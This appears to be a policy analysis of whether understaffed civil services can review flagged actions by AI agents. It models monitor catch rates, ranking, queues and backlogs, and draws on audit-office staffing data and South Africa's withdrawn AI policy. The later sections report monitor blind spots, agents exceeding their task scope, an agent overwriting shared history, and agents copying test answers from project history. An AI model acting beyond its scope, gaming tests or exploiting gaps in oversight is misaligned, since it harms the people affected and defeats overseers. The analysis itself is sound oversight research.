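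Batista and colleagues cite a survey of top academic achievers from five countries, who earned on average $35,000 to $79,000 a year more after migrating, an increase of 53 to 600 percent depending on the country. At the upper end, a ministry would have to pay seven times the local salary to match the foreign offer. The gap is probably smaller for the average security engineer, because top students are not typical of IT staff and emigrants may well be people who stood to gain more than most by leaving.

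Specialists can also take a foreign job without moving, and emigration figures miss them. GSMA's interviewees describe experienced Egyptian AI professionals who either relocate or work remotely for companies in Europe and the Gulf, where salaries are much higher. This leaves Egypt with too few senior people and too many junior ones, and one interviewee described the graduates as having "raw skills". Six of the 11 experts also named international companies as a source of demand for African AI talent. This testimony comes from a handful of people and doesn't show how common these moves and remote jobs are. But if Egypt is at all typical, a national headcount overstates the pool of experienced reviewers, because it includes people who already work for foreign companies.

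A ministry loses a specialist whether they emigrate or take a job with a local employer. Banks and telecoms companies want the same people, but the pay gaps in the *Science* review compare earnings before and after emigration, not pay at a ministry and a bank. A local bank almost certainly offers a smaller raise than a foreign employer, but taking the job requires no visa or separation from family. Local banks could therefore easily take more people from the civil service than emigration does.

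What matters to the ministry is how long its reviewers stay. Suppose it takes nine months to fill an empty post, a new reviewer needs six months to learn the pension system, and everyone stays at least that long. The share of time in which a post has a trained reviewer is then:

share = (average stay − 0.5 years) ÷ (average stay + 0.75 years)

| Average stay | Share of time with a trained reviewer | Trained reviewers in four posts, on average |
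|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 88% | 3.5 |
| 5 years | 78% | 3.1 |
| 3 years | 67% | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 55% | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 29% | 1.1 |

The nine months and six months are invented figures, and a civil service that recruits slowly could need far longer. If reviewers stay two years on average, the ministry gets the work of about two trained reviewers from its four posts, which it cannot always fill. Reviewers who leave can also take with them knowledge that a successor will not pick up in six months, such as which unusual agent behaviour is harmless.

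### Whether emigration builds the pool

In a research review, Batista and colleagues argue that the prospect of emigrating often leaves a country with more skilled people, because it encourages more people to train than eventually leave. Economists used to treat skilled emigration mostly as a loss. The review concentrates on studies that can separate cause from coincidence, for example by comparing groups before and after a sudden change in visa rules.

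The clearest case is nursing in the Philippines. Between 2000 and 2006 the United States issued more visas to foreign nurses, and 26,835 Filipino nurses moved there. Over the same years the Philippines licensed 113,775 new nurses, about four for every one who left. Some of them would have trained without the extra visas, and others who trained because of the visas qualified after 2006. One study estimated that the visa change led to nine newly licensed nurses for each one who moved abroad.

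A study of Indian IT workers covers skills closer to those a reviewer needs. When the United States relaxed its limit on visas for skilled workers, more Indians learned computer science. A 10 percent rise in Indians' earnings in the United States, caused by migration, increased IT employment in India by 5.8 percent. Workers who came home when their visas expired helped move IT production from the United States to India.

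India and the Philippines are large middle-income countries with many colleges, and Filipino private colleges expanded quickly to meet the demand. Batista and colleagues acknowledge that poorer and more fragile countries may see different results, because people there have fewer places to train. But they also cite a study of 53 African countries, which found that higher emigration of doctors and nurses did not substantially reduce the number working at home. This finding is a serious objection to the idea that emigration explains a shortage of specialists.

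The shortage may also come from where specialists work within a country. When Nigeria's government randomly assigned new doctors to rural communities, infant mortality there fell substantially and the gap between town and country disappeared. The country had the doctors, but they were in the wrong places. A ministry's missing reviewers may likewise work at a nearby bank, in which case keeping them from emigrating would not provide reviewers for the pension register. And if the ministry has no approved post for a reviewer, an engineer's emigration does not reduce its reviewing staff.

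The larger problem for a ministry that already has agents is the delay before new specialists are ready. Imagine a country with 100 experienced specialists, where arrivals and departures balance until foreign employers start hiring an extra 10 a year. If this attracts students at the Philippine rate of nine for each departure, an extra 90 begin a degree every year. The degree takes four years and becoming experienced takes four more, so the first of these students are ready after eight years. These figures are illustrative, and security engineers may respond differently from nurses.

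For the first eight years the country loses specialists and gains none, which leaves it with 20 experienced ones. After that, 90 new specialists become available each year. If the only departures are the 10 people foreign employers hire each year, the country is back to 100 specialists by the end of the ninth year and far above that soon afterwards. If only two extra students enrol for each departure, recovery takes until the end of the sixteenth year. If only one does, the number stays at 20.

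The economists who find a gain and the official who complains of a loss can therefore both be right, depending on the year. A study of Eastern Europe shows the same sequence on a smaller scale. After workers from new member states gained access to the wider European labour market, labour costs in their home countries rose by 7 percent and productivity fell by 6 percent, but both effects faded as firms adjusted. A civil service with one pay scale for all its engineers will probably take longer to adjust, because it can't raise pay just for the people it most needs, as firms can.

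New graduates can still help in the meantime. Egypt's surplus of junior staff suggests that some ministries could hire people with a good technical education now, and a junior working beside an experienced pensions clerk might catch the error about the widows. But juniors learn to judge unusual cases partly by watching senior specialists, whom foreign employers prefer.

Emigrants who return can shorten this wait. According to Batista and colleagues, when an African scientist who trained in the United States comes home, colleagues who never left publish 12 percent more. At a large company in India, employees whose managers had worked abroad filed more American patents. Someone returning from a foreign security team could plausibly help the four people at the hypothetical ministry in a similar way. But the ministry would still have to persuade that person to choose it over a bank, and the evidence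 comes from laboratories and companies, not ministries. Emigrants who stay abroad can also pass on knowledge, and some might review flags remotely.

In the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *Brain drain or brain gain?*, Dean Yang, who co-wrote the review, argues that governments should raise the benefits of emigration rather than try to restrict it, for instance by building training capacity and making it easier to return. Ghana seems to be taking a similar approach. Graphic Online reports that the country's security authority has planned agreements that would let Ghanaian professionals practise in other countries without a further licence. If Ghanaians respond as Filipino nurses did, the agreements could draw many more of them into the field. Until those newcomers have some years of experience, though, the agreements would mainly make Ghana's already accredited specialists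 easier to hire abroad.

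## How much of their staff's time civil services can spare for review

A specialist on the payroll is not a full-time reviewer. The hypothetical ministry's four potential reviewers also maintain databases, respond to security alerts and write reports. The number of flags they can examine depends on how much time those duties leave:

review budget = reviewers × hours each spends on review ÷ hours per case

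If a case takes 15 minutes on average, ten reviewers who each spend five hours a day on review can examine 200 cases, nearly all of the 202 flags the monitor raises. Five hours is probably close to the limit even for someone hired only to review, after allowing for breaks, meetings, handovers and leave.

| Reviewers | Hours each spends on review per day | Cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 200 |
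| 10 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the number of reviewers and the hours each can spend on review both fall to a fifth, so total review hours fall to a twenty-fifth. Losing hours reduces review capacity as much as losing the same proportion of reviewers, but it is harder to notice because a staff list shows names and posts, not how people spend their time.

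The ministry is closest to the bottom row. If its specialists stay two years on average, trained reviewers hold about two of its four posts at any one time, and each could plausibly spare an hour a day.

The formula somewhat overestimates how many cases people with so little time can review. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to log in and pick up where they stopped, that takes up 3 percent of a five-hour session but 17 percent of a one-hour session. Two reviewers with an hour each would then get through six or seven cases, not eight. Long cases are also a problem. If 19 cases in 20 take 10 minutes and the twentieth takes 110, the average is still 15. Reviewing the merge of 312 pairs of pension records would be one of the long cases, and a reviewer with one hour a day could not finish it until the next day, by which time the payments might have gone out.

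If the ministry's agents also work at weekends, the monitor raises about 1,400 flags a week, but even ten reviewers working five days would examine only 1,000.

### Where the hours go

A week in the life of one of the ministry's specialists might look like this:

| Task | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Keeping the pension and payment systems running | 14 |
| A second role, such as data protection officer | 7 |
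| Security incidents | 6 |
| Reports and meetings, including those for donors | 4 |
| Leave, illness and training, averaged over the year | 4 |
| Reviewing flagged agent actions | 5 |

These hours are invented, and a real ministry could replace them with its own by asking staff to keep a time diary for a month.

Staff review flags only in the time their other tasks leave, so when the number of reviewers falls, the hours each can spend on review tend to fall too. If one of the two reviewers resigns and the other has to take over one hour a day of the leaver's duties, the number of cases they can review drops from eight a day to none, rather than to four. The ministry could cut other work instead, but a manager short of staff will be tempted to cut review first. Flags can go unread for a long time before anyone complains, whereas every pensioner in the country knows by the end of the month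 if the payment system breaks down.

Security incidents take up time unevenly. An average of six hours a week could mean several quiet weeks followed by two in which both reviewers work only on an incident. The monitor would raise at least 2,000 flags in those two weeks, and nobody would examine them. An intruder in the ministry's network may also be able to plant text that the agents follow as instructions, so the agents could misbehave more often while nobody is reviewing their actions.

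Second roles are hardest to get rid of in small organisations, because legal duties such as data protection apply however few staff there are. National audit offices, which check governments' accounts, are an extreme case. The smallest have fewer than 10 employees and the largest more than 5,000, according to the *World Public Sector Report 2025* from the United Nations' economic and social department (UN DESA). The report notes that small offices give up more of their existing work when they take on something new, and have room for a narrower range of skills.

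Donors can take up staff time as well as provide money. In the INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* (2023), a survey of national audit offices, 83 percent of those in developing countries had received outside support to build their capacity between 2020 and 2022. Much of it paid for training in the offices' core work, so it may well have saved more staff time than it took up. But staff on a donor project usually have to host visits, write progress reports and attend meetings. In a ministry's IT unit, the people who can explain technical matters to a donor are likely to be the same people who can judge a flagged action.

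### Empty posts

A hiring freeze applies to every post, but it shrinks teams fastest where people leave soonest. Suppose the ministry starts with four reviewers who stay two years on average, and each has the same chance of leaving every month. It can expect to have 2.4 of them left after a one-year freeze and 1.5 after two years. If it started with four clerks who stay ten years on average, it could expect to have 3.6 left after one year and 3.3 after two.

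Under a limit on the public wage bill, by contrast, the ministry may be free to hire, but it can raise an engineer's pay only by spending less on other staff. A post may therefore go years without a qualified applicant.

National audit offices are the closest comparison for which data exist. Like a ministry's reviewers, their staff are skilled public employees who judge other people's actions, and most of the offices follow civil service pay scales. The INTOSAI Development Initiative, which helps these offices develop, surveyed 166 of them in 2023. Only 49 percent had full control over staff pay, and the organisation suggests that this makes it hard to compete with private audit firms for staff. 39 percent had practices for retaining staff and preparing successors.

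An approved budget doesn't guarantee filled posts either. In the same survey, 44 percent of the offices reported that the government had interfered with their budgets, for example by cutting the amount they proposed, holding back payments or releasing funds late. A ministry's IT unit has less independence than an audit office, so the finance ministry is unlikely to treat it any better.

A chapter from the same stocktaking exercise, the INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Increased focus on quality is needed to enable effective audit practices*, breaks down the offices' opinions of their own staffing:

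| Opinion of current staff | Share of audit offices |
|---|---|
| Enough people, with the right skills | 37% |
| Too few people | 32% |
| Too few people, and skills lacking too | 20% |
| Skills lacking | 10% |

About half of the offices say they have too few people, and 30 percent say their staff lack skills. The share with adequate staff was almost the same in 2020, at 39 percent, so the shortage doesn't seem to be a temporary effect of the pandemic. Even in high-income countries, more than 40 percent of offices called their staff inadequate in numbers, skills or both.

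UN DESA, using the same survey, describes the share of offices with adequate staff as "significantly lower" in the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable states. The differences in who controls hiring are large:

| | All audit offices | Least developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent in recruiting auditors | 50% | Slightly over 30% |
| Law largely or fully provides for financial and operational independence | 67% | Under half |

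Almost 20 percent of the audit offices in the least developed countries have no independence in recruiting auditors. They have to wait for another part of government to find them staff, and it may have different priorities.

The INTOSAI Development Initiative reports that 11 percent of audit offices in small island states have adequate staff, against 47 percent elsewhere. Some small islands are rich and well run, so the gap is probably due partly to size as well as poverty. An office with eight employees has trouble covering every skill, whatever its budget.

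Funding seems to matter a good deal to whether audit offices have enough staff. Of the offices that consider their funding sufficient, 60 percent also consider their staff adequate, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Part of this gap may come from offices that are dissatisfied with everything. Still, an office can't hire another auditor without the money to pay one, and only 7 percent of the French-speaking audit offices in Sub-Saharan Africa, apparently one out of about 15, report sufficient funds.

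All of these figures are the offices' own assessments, and they could be biased in either direction. An office that wants a bigger budget has a reason to call its staff inadequate, but offices also tend to describe their own work favourably. Of the offices that audit financial statements, 68 percent say they cover at least three quarters of the statements they receive, while separate assessments of a sample of offices put the share at 46 percent.

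Ministries are probably in a worse position than audit offices. Audit offices can recruit from a long-established profession, and their staff audit full time under a legal mandate. A ministry's reviewers need rarer skills and fit the work around other jobs. If most audit offices are still short of people, a ministry that starts using AI agents is unlikely to have specialists with time to spare for review.

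### South Africa's draft AI policy

Staff who have time to check a document may still not do so. On 10 April 2026 South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national AI policy for public comment. Cabinet had already approved it, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). At least six of the 86-page draft's 67 references were to sources that did not exist, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The news outlet News24 exposed them about two weeks after publication, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April.

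In a statement reproduced in Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026), Malatsi first said the most plausible cause was "AI-generated citations" that officials had included "without proper verification". At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May he added that nobody had disclosed the use of AI or warned that some references could not be verified. The department had not caught the problem through its own processes and began internal checks only after the News24 report. Malatsi called the problem "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

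The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told the same hearing that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document. Jordan-Dyani also said that officials had translated a Chilean document from Spanish and used it as background. When the committee's chairperson asked whether the false references had come from that document, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it, because the investigation was still going on.

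Malatsi said in September that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback to the department from the first draft of the policy on, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. But the reviewers evidently read the policy and not its references. Later that month Whitehead (2026), in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, quoted the minister admitting this.

At five minutes each, one person could have checked all 67 references in under six hours. If exactly six were false, checking 20 at random would have taken less than two hours and had an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of them. A government department can nearly always find two hours, so lack of time is a poor explanation for what happened. It seems more likely that no one had the job of checking references and that everyone assumed the drafters had done it. In the review formula, the department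 had plenty of people, but each spent zero hours on this check.

A lack of expertise does not explain it well either, because checking whether a journal article exists takes only a search engine and some time. The department does lack expertise. When MPs asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy in a field moving as fast as AI, Malatsi answered, "The truth of the matter is we don't."

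Preventing the mistake would have taken little work, but repairing it has been slow. Malatsi appointed a panel of seven unpaid outside experts to advise on a new draft and check its evidence, while the department remains responsible for writing it. In May the department planned to publish the draft in January 2027, but by October the date had slipped to March 2027 at the earliest, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026).

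The South African case involved a draft policy rather than an agent's action, and South Africa is a comparatively capable state. Both differences make the case more worrying for the hypothetical ministry. A draft policy changes nothing until the government adopts it, and anyone could download this one and look up the references, whereas journalists can't read the command log of a pension register. South Africa also had newsrooms that would investigate a bibliography and enough experts to fill an unpaid panel, and many poorer states have fewer of both. However, one episode can't show how often officials skip such checks, partly because checks that go well don't make the news.

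### Whether a junior official can stop a minister's system

A reviewer who has time to recognise the bad merge still has to get it stopped. If the ministry holds every flagged action until a reviewer approves it, even a junior official can stop the merge by withholding approval. But if 202 actions are flagged a day and there is time to review only eight, 194 would be waiting at the end of the first day, nearly all of them harmless. Senior officials would soon want the software to release them automatically. Once it does, a reviewer who objects to an action has to ask for it to be stopped or reversed, and may have to ask the people who bought the system.

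Audit offices have much stronger protection than a ministry's reviewer, but many still cannot work freely. The INTOSAI Development Initiative reports that in the 2023 survey, 80 percent of audit offices had laws protecting their heads through measures such as security of tenure and legal immunity, yet 15 percent reported severe interference in choosing what to audit. In fragile states, 56 percent of offices said they were free to plan and conduct their audits, compared with 80 percent elsewhere. According to UN DESA, a large majority of offices in the least developed countries and small island states say their governments carry out the recommendations of performance audits to a limited extent or not at all. Governments sometimes lack the capacity to act on the advice rather than the will, but the problems go uncorrected in either case.

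Writing the reviewer's powers into a regulation would only partly help. Karl Eirik Schjøtt-Pedersen, chair of the INTOSAI Development Initiative's board, said that informal and political factors, as well as formal rules, shape what audit offices can do, according to INTOSAI Journal's *The Global Project Findings* (2026). A junior analyst may have the legal right to hold the payment run but know that a false alarm could hurt their career.

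Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that in November the officials redrafting South Africa's AI policy told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief MPs on it. This is a small example of how closely officials keep to their mandates, and civil servants are normally careful about speaking for a minister. But officials used to asking permission before they describe a draft will probably also ask before they switch off a minister's payment system.

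Asking permission to stop a command also uses up review time. Suppose that each stop requires a written justification and a director's signature, and that getting both takes the reviewer 90 minutes. For someone with one hour a day for review, that is a day and a half of review time, enough to examine six other cases. Clearing the command takes no extra time. A reviewer who is unsure about the merge therefore has a practical reason to let it through, even before considering what the director will think of the interruption.

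## How a smaller review budget lowers the share of misbehaviour caught

The hypothetical ministry gets about 202 flags a day. It can examine 200, 40 or 8 of them, depending on how many reviewers it has and how much time they can spare. Examining 8 covers only 4 percent of the flags, but it may catch much more than 4 percent of the misbehaviour among them if reviewers choose the flags most likely to involve misbehaviour.

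The calculations below assume that reviewers recognise 90 percent of the misbehaviour they examine. Real accuracy varies with workload and skill, but holding it fixed makes the effect of the budget easier to see. The catch rate, or share of all misbehaviour caught, is proportional to this accuracy, so anyone who thinks 45 percent is more realistic can halve the results.

### Opening flags in no useful order

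Suppose the reviewers open flags as they arrive, or work through them by district. If the order has nothing to do with how suspicious the actions are, every flag has the same chance of getting examined, and:

catch rate = hit rate × share of flags examined × reviewer accuracy

The ministry's monitor flags 80 percent of misbehaviour. With a review budget of 40 cases a day, the catch rate is 80% × (40 ÷ 201.6) × 90%, or about 14 percent. The rate is about 71 percent with 200 cases a day and 3 percent with 8. The ministry's agents misbehave twice a day on average, so reviewers who check 8 cases a day catch one act about every 17 days.

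Here, the share of misbehaviour caught falls in exact proportion to the review budget. Each hour of review catches as much misbehaviour as any other, so a ministry that loses half its review hours catches half as much.

### Opening the most suspicious flags first

The monitor gives every action a score, so software can sort the flags and show reviewers the highest scores first. If they stop after 40 cases, the result is the same as if the monitor had flagged only the 40 most suspicious actions and the reviewers had examined them all. The budget sets the threshold, and the share of flags examined drops out of the formula:

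catch rate = hit rate at the threshold the budget sets × reviewer accuracy

Because misbehaviour is so rare, harmless actions take up nearly all of the review budget. The highest false-alarm rate the ministry can handle is therefore roughly its daily budget divided by its 20,000 daily actions, or 1 percent for a budget of 200 cases, 0.2 percent for 40 and 0.04 percent for 8. The catch rate depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor still flags when its threshold is strict enough to keep false alarms this low.

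Signal detection theory describes this with a curve that plots the monitor's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. At the strictest threshold the monitor flags nothing, so both rates are zero. For a good monitor, the curve climbs steeply at first, because the highest-scoring actions include the most misbehaviour for each harmless action, and flattens as the threshold loosens.

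The ministry's monitor is at the point on this curve with 1 percent false alarms and 80 percent hits. If reviewers open a random fifth of the flags, both rates fall to a fifth, 0.2 percent and 16 percent, which is on the straight line between that point and zero. If they open the highest-scoring fifth, they stay on the curve, at 0.2 percent false alarms and 61 percent hits. The curve is above the straight line, so the second method finds nearly four times as much misbehaviour for the same workload of 40 cases.

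The exact figures depend on how the monitor's scores are distributed. The usual simplification is that the scores of harmless actions and of misbehaviour both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, then measures how well the monitor separates them. The strong monitor in the table below has a separation of 3.17 and flags 80 percent of misbehaviour at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The weak monitor has a separation of 2 and flags only 37 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

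With the strong monitor and a budget of 40 cases, about 38.8 of the cases reviewed are harmless, or 0.194 percent of all harmless actions. If the scores of harmless actions follow a bell curve, the threshold for review is 2.89 standard deviations above their average. Misbehaviour scores 3.17 on average, which is 0.28 above the threshold, so 61 percent of it is reviewed. Reviewers recognise 90 percent of the misbehaviour they review, so they catch 55 percent of all misbehaviour.

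| Cases a day | Strong monitor, no order | Strong monitor, ranked | Weak monitor, no order | Weak monitor, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 71% | 72% | 33% | 33% |
| 40 | 14% | 55% | 7% | 17% |
| 8 | 3% | 37% | 1% | 8% |

The order in which reviewers open flags matters a great deal unless they can open nearly all of them. With a strong monitor, if the review budget is cut from 200 cases to 8, the ministry loses about half of its catches when flags are ranked and 96 percent when they aren't.

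Reviewers make most of their catches in the first few cases of the day. With the strong monitor, the top 8 cases yield an average of 0.75 catches a day, the next 32 yield 0.35, and the following 160 yield 0.34. Reviewing those last 160 cases takes 40 hours of skilled time, compared with two hours for the first 8.

Monitor quality can matter more than the number of reviewers. Two reviewers who each work an hour a day with a strong monitor catch 37 percent of misbehaviour, slightly more than ten reviewers who each work five hours a day with a weak monitor.

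### How far to trust the table

If the agents misbehaved twice as often, the ranked catch rates would barely change, because harmless actions would still fill most of the review budget. The assumption that every case takes 15 minutes matters more. The most suspicious actions are probably more complicated than average, so reviewers who start with them will get through fewer cases.

Software that ranks actions also can't identify the day's 40 most suspicious until the day is over, and by then they have run. A ministry that wants to stop actions before they run can instead set a fixed threshold that normally produces 40 flags a day. Chance alone will then move the daily number by about six in either direction, so on some days the reviewers will have a few too many.

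The most fragile assumption is that scores follow a bell curve, especially for the smallest budget, where the result depends entirely on the few highest-scoring harmless actions. If 20 harmless actions a day, such as routine bulk corrections to bank details from district offices, looked more alarming than any misbehaviour, a team reviewing 200 cases a day with the strong monitor would still catch 71 percent of misbehaviour, almost as much as before. A team reviewing 40 would catch 47 percent, and a team reviewing 8 would catch nothing because the harmless corrections would take up all its reviews.

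Published tests seldom cover thresholds this strict. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) judge monitors by the share of misuse they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate, because whoever runs an agent can stop or escalate only a small share of harmless activity. They avoid the F1 score, a common alternative, because it changes with how frequent misuse is in the test data. But they allow false alarms on up to 10 percent of harmless runs. If that rate applied to each action, the ministry would get about 2,000 false alarms a day. It could therefore learn little from a monitor's result on their test about how much misbehaviour the monitor would catch if staff could review only 8 or 40 cases.

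Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures closer to the range the ministry needs. Claude Code's auto mode uses a monitor to approve or block the coding agent's actions in place of the user. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If the bell-curve assumption holds, the separation is about 3.6, somewhat better than the strong monitor's. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent, which puts the separation between about 3.2 and 4. The 52 cases were also probably easier to catch than average, because somebody had already noticed them. At the 0.04 percent false-alarm rate that an 8-case budget allows, a test of this size would contain only about four false alarms,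 too few for a reliable measurement.

The weak monitor also resembles a real one. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested an AI model that inspected every action in an agent's run. It detected 81.5 percent of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8 percent of safe ones. A version that inspected only actions matching certain rules detected 72.8 percent of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 5.9 percent of safe ones. Both results correspond to a separation of about 2.1. They count whole runs rather than single actions, so the comparison with the ministry is loose, but they show that a separation of 2 is not unrealistically low.

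### When misbehaviour looks ordinary

Ranking helps only if misbehaviour tends to get higher scores than harmless actions. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a type of misbehaviour for which this largely did not hold. They gave three coding agents routine jobs, such as restarting services and deleting old files, and recorded whether each agent's built-in checker blocked actions that went beyond what the task allowed.

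| Agent | Blocked, of actions beyond the task's scope | Blocked, of authorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Qwen Code | 20% of 35 | 31% of 49 |
| Codex | 7% of 84 | 10% of 116 |

Two of the three checkers blocked a larger share of the authorised actions than of the unauthorised ones. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest one. Replacing the checker with a stronger model from the same company did not help Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the software treats a refusal as a block.

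The checkers missed violations mostly because they lacked information. In 132 of the 143 cases, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, the user asked for the deletion of old files from a range of jobs without saying whose files, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request and resubmitted the same actions, the checkers missed between 8 and 26 percent of the violations and blocked fewer authorised actions. Separation on the bell-curve scale rose from about zero to between 2.5 and 3.5. The added rules were the same ones that defined the right answers, so this is close to the best that such checkers could do with perfect instructions.

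A similar gap could easily arise in the pension register. If an agent wrongly merges the two records of a widow who receives two pensions, the command looks just like thousands of correct merges of real duplicates. A monitor without information about such cases is unlikely to give the merge a higher suspicion score.

Suppose that half of the ministry's misbehaviour is of this ordinary-looking kind, with the same scores as harmless actions, while the other half stands out as before. With the strong monitor and ranked review, the catch rates become:

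| Cases a day | All misbehaviour stands out | Half looks ordinary | All looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72% | 36% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 55% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 37% | 19% | 0.04% |

In the last column, reviewers do no better than if they picked actions from the log at random. If misbehaviour scored lower than the average harmless action, ranking would be worse than random, because it would put misbehaviour towards the bottom of the list. More reviewers would help little in either case, since even 200 cases are only 1 percent of the agents' actions.

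The ministry would have trouble noticing the problem from its own records. In the middle column, nearly every case it catches comes from the half that stands out. Anyone reviewing those cases would see that the monitor had scored almost all of them highly, and might conclude that it ranks misbehaviour well.

Monitors can also give low scores to actions they have examined closely. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* examined ten unsafe runs that full inspection caught but partial inspection missed. In five, the selection rules skipped the decisive action, so the monitor never scored it. In the other five, the monitor inspected the relevant actions but scored them too low. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user asked the agent to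 "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the agent overwrote the project's shared history.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example of a monitor missing misbehaviour that it had not been told to look for. In a programming test, some agents searched the project's history for the correct answer and copied it. An AI model acting as judge called one such search "a routine investigation step" and reversed that judgement only after reading a report that described the trick.

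Zhong and colleagues' own tool instead compares groups of agents and puts first the actions that are unusually common in one group. In three tests, reviewers following this order would have reached the first confirmed misbehaviour after 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 if they had picked at random. This suggests a useful order need not depend on a suspicion score. However, misbehaviour in these tests was far more common than 1 in 10,000, and the tests measured how soon reviewers would find the first case, not what share of cases they would catch. The ministry would also need a second group of agents doing comparable work.

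### The backlog

So far, the reviewers have dropped any flags they could not examine by the end of the day. A conscientious team may prefer to keep every flag and review them in the order they arrive. If two full-time reviewers can together examine 40 cases a day and 202 arrive, the backlog grows by about 162 cases a day.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) analyses the same problem for patent offices, courts and scientific journals that receive growing numbers of AI-written submissions. Each period's backlog is the previous backlog plus new work minus capacity, or zero if that is negative. If new work exceeds capacity on average, the backlog grows without limit. The expected wait is the backlog divided by the number of cases reviewers complete per day.

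| Working days since the start | Flags waiting | Wait for a new flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 4 working days |
| 5 | 808 | 20 working days |
| 20 | 3,232 | 81 working days |
| 60 | 9,695 | 242 working days |

After a month, a newly flagged change to a bank account waits about 16 weeks for a reviewer, and several pension payments may go to the wrong account in the meantime. By the formula, the team still catches 14 percent of misbehaviour, but the delay keeps growing. If it cleared unread flags from the queue every evening, it would catch the same 14 percent within a day. Ranking the flags first would raise that to 55 percent. The ministry should still store the old flags, because they will help an investigator trace earlier cases once somebody finds a pattern, but reviewing them in order makes little sense.

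A growing backlog is visible, but if reviewers respond by approving flagged actions faster and less carefully, the queue shrinks and people may not notice a problem. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and warn that it can last a long time before a particular failure reveals it.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, compares the average wait for review with the time during which somebody can still easily undo the action. If the wait is longer, the review is too slow to count as oversight, even when the queue is stable. Pramod and colleagues apply a similar rule in their test, giving a monitor no credit if its first flag comes after the harm is complete.

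The wait for review rises sharply near full capacity. Ten full-time reviewers can examine 200 cases a day, so at 201.6 flags a day their backlog slowly grows without end. With an eleventh reviewer, the standard queueing formula in *SARC* gives an average wait of about 12 minutes, assuming flags arrive at random while reviewers are working and review times vary widely around 15 minutes. A ministry with just enough reviewers can therefore go from prompt review to an ever-growing queue when one person leaves.

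*SARC* proposes that the software refuse any action that no reviewer can judge in time. If reviewers judged 40 cases a day in no particular order, this rule would stop about 78 percent of misbehaviour, because any misbehaviour the monitor flagged would be blocked unless a reviewer wrongly approved it. The rule would also block about 160 harmless actions a day, any of which could be a pensioner's legitimate change of address or bank account.

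### Misbehaviour that repeats

A faulty agent may make the same mistake many times, which gives the reviewers more chances to notice. If each act has the same catch rate and the outcomes are independent, the chance of catching at least one of k acts is:

1 − (1 − catch rate)^k

| Catch rate for each act | How the ministry gets it | 5 acts | 20 acts | Acts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
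| 3% | 8 cases, strong monitor, no order | 13% | 44% | 104 |
| 8% | 8 cases, weak monitor, ranked | 34% | 80% | 37 |
| 14% | 40 cases, strong monitor, no order | 54% | 95% | 20 |
| 37% | 8 cases, strong monitor, ranked | 90% | Over 99% | 7 |

Even a small team that catches a low share of mistakes will usually find one that an agent repeats every day. This is a reason to keep reviewing, particularly if the damage is reversible. Once reviewers recognise one wrong merge, they can search the log for similar ones and restore all the records together.

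When reviewers catch a smaller share of misbehaviour, more harmful acts go through before the first catch. The average is six at a catch rate of 14 percent and 34 at 3 percent. If each act stops one widow's pension, an average of 34 widows lose their pensions at the lower rate before anyone in the ministry sees the pattern, unless one of them complains first.

The formula is also too optimistic when the acts resemble each other, because the monitor tends to give them similar scores. In the ministry with 8 cases a day, ranked flags and half of its misbehaviour looking ordinary, the overall catch rate is 19 percent, which would imply a 98 percent chance of catching a fault that repeats 20 times. But after 20 repetitions a conspicuous fault is almost certain to be caught, while an ordinary-looking one has a less than 1 percent chance. If the two kinds are equally likely, the overall chance is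 only about 50 percent.

Repetition does not help when the first act does irreversible harm. If the merge of 312 pairs runs before the overnight payments, 40 widows lose their pensions at once. The ministry's chance of preventing this is the catch rate for a single act, provided the review comes in time. A ministry with a small budget can reasonably rely on repetition for address changes, but not for deleted records or large payments.

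### Why random checks can't vouch for the monitor

All of these calculations assume that the monitor's hit rate is known. A random sample of the actions that the monitor let through will rarely contain enough misbehaviour to measure that rate, but finding no misbehaviour in a long run of samples could perhaps at least show that the monitor misses very little.

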